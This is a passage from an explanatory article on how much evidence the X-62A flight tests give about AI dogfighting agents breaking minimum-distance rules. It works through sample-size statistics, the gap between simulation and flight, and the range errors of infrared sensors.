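Counting fights instead of flights gives a larger sample. DARPA quotes Hefron as reporting "numerous test points" on each flight in December 2022. If every flight contained ten fights, there were 210 in all, and the upper limit drops to 1.4 percent per fight. But fights on the same flight share the weather, the aircraft and often the agent, so they are not independent. Statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective sample size:

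$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

where $n$ is the number of flights, $m$ is the number of fights in each and $r$ measures how alike the fights on one flight are, from 0 to 1. With $r$ at 0.3, the 210 fights are worth only about 57 independent ones, and the limit rises to 5 percent per fight.

The flight-critical software also changed between flights. Kohler reports more than 100,000 lines of changes across the 21 flights. Retraining a network can change all its weights without changing a line of code, so the line count may understate how much the agents changed.

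The 13 percent limit survives this in one sense. If each flight has its own violation rate $p_i$, and $\bar p$ is the average of these rates, then

$$\prod_{i=1}^{21}(1-p_i) \le (1-\bar p)^{21}$$

A clean record is therefore at least as strong evidence about the average violation rate when the agents differ as when they all have the same rate. But the average includes versions that nobody will fly again. Suppose 20 flights used agents that never break a rule, and one used an agent that breaks a rule half the time. The average rate is 2.4 percent, and there is a 50 percent chance that all 21 flights are clean. If the newest version has made three clean flights, those flights alone can't exclude a violation rate of 63 percent.

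Software changes may well have made the later agents safer, as Shield AI reports for its closure rule. But the reason to think so is what the engineers changed, and the number of clean flights can't confirm it.

### The testers' reply

The testers relied on extensive simulation of the agents as well as the 21 flights. They ran the simulations first and used the flights partly to check the simulator. This is reasonable, but how much it helps depends on what the team measured.

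Suppose the simulator gives a violation rate of one in 10,000 fights. If the flights show only that the rate is below 5 percent per fight, the real rate could be up to 500 times as high as the simulated one. In the earlier example of closest approaches, modest delays and gusts made violations 70 times as common, and simply counting violations in flight would miss an increase of that size.

The recorded distances are much more informative. In that example, the standard deviation of the closest approach grew from 100 feet in simulation to 130 in the air. With 50 independent fights, the sampling error in a standard deviation is about 10 percent, so the testers would probably notice a 30 percent increase. They could then correct the simulator and recalculate the violation rate without waiting for a violation. The ACE team recorded flight data and could have made this comparison, but it hasn't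 published one. The method can't predict failures of a different kind, such as an agent behaving strangely when it loses track of its opponent.

The graded build-up adds similar evidence. If an agent in a defensive start passes much closer to the other aircraft than the simulator predicted, the testers can stop before they try a head-on pass. This makes the first violation less likely to be serious, but it doesn't measure how often an agent will break a rule in the hardest starts.

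The X-62A also has protections that don't depend on the agent. Calspan describes the aircraft's unmodified safety systems as the "ultimate risk mitigator" for testing AI on it. Those systems and the safety pilot are good reasons to let an agent fly before anyone can prove it safe, but they aren't evidence about the agent itself.

### Knowing where the other aircraft is

An agent can keep a minimum distance only as well as it knows where the other aircraft is. Valpiani told Aerospace America that DARPA's agents on the X-62A had "perfect" information. Two accounts differ on how the agents got it, but in both, they didn't have to find the opponent themselves. Search describes the opponent sending its own position, while Kohler told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*) that human operators locked onto the targets in the 2024 fights.

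An infrared sensor like the one in HAVE HEAT measures direction well, but it doesn't measure distance directly. One way to estimate distance is to move sideways and watch how the direction changes. If the jet moves a distance $b$ across its line of sight to a stationary target, and the direction changes by a small angle $\Delta\theta$ (in radians), then

$$\rho \approx \frac{b}{\Delta\theta}, \qquad \delta\rho \approx \frac{\rho^2}{b}\,\delta\theta$$

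where $\rho$ is the distance and $\delta\rho$ is the error caused by an error $\delta\theta$ in the angle. With a sideways movement of 1,000 feet and an angular error of a tenth of a degree, the distance is wrong by about 175 feet at a range of 10,000 feet and by nearly 1,600 feet at 30,000.

A real opponent is harder to deal with because it moves. A tracking program can allow for steady motion, but not for an unexpected turn. If an opponent 10,000 feet away moves 50 feet sideways and the program doesn't account for it, the estimated distance is off by about 500 feet. A jet in a 6 g turn moves that far sideways in less than three-quarters of a second.

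The method works worst when two aircraft are about to collide. If both fly straight at constant speed on a collision course, the direction from each to the other stays the same until they meet, so it gives no information about distance. The agent would have to manoeuvre, use the target's growing brightness as a rough guide, or get the distance from another sensor. Lockheed Martin describes the infrared data as classified and doesn't explain how its agent judged distance.

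Larger measurement errors require larger margins. If the standard deviation of the measured separation grows from 50 feet, as in the earlier example, to 300, the margin needed for 99.9 percent confidence grows from about 155 feet to 930. A tenth of a second's delay in a head-on pass adds 176 feet. An agent with a 1,000-foot limit would then have to stay about 2,100 feet away, which would have ruled out the closest pass in September 2023.

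Sensors also lose their targets. New Atlas describes real sensor data as ambiguous, incomplete and noisy, and a forward-facing sensor can't detect an opponent behind the jet. During a gap in tracking, an opponent in a 6 g turn can end up about 95 feet from his predicted path after one second and about 860 feet after three. An agent that still relies on its last estimate may steer into him, but if it treats every place he could have reached as occupied, it will soon have to break off the fight.

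A human pilot who loses track of the opponent has to call "knock it off". An agent could likewise break off when the uncertainty in the opponent's position exceeds a set distance. In training, the other aircraft could also transmit its exact position to a safety filter while the agent fights using only its sensors. The filter would protect both crews, and engineers could compare the agent's estimates with the opponent's actual position after each flight. A real enemy wouldn't transmit its position, but training rules don't apply in combat.

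AIR is meant to test agents under these conditions. Valpiani says the VENOM jets will use the same sensors and communications as the rest of the fleet. He called this a "sea change" because all earlier Air Force and DARPA research on combat autonomy had used some simulated stand-in. His claim about earlier research is a little too sweeping given HAVE HEAT, although HAVE HEAT tested intercepts rather than a full fight.

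The agents are to start with dogfights, move on to one-against-one fights at longer range, and then fight in teams of two and of four. A four-against-four fight has 28 distances to maintain between pairs of aircraft, compared with one when there are only two aircraft. Each agent has to stay clear of seven others, three of them on its own side, and its sensors may not detect all of them at once.
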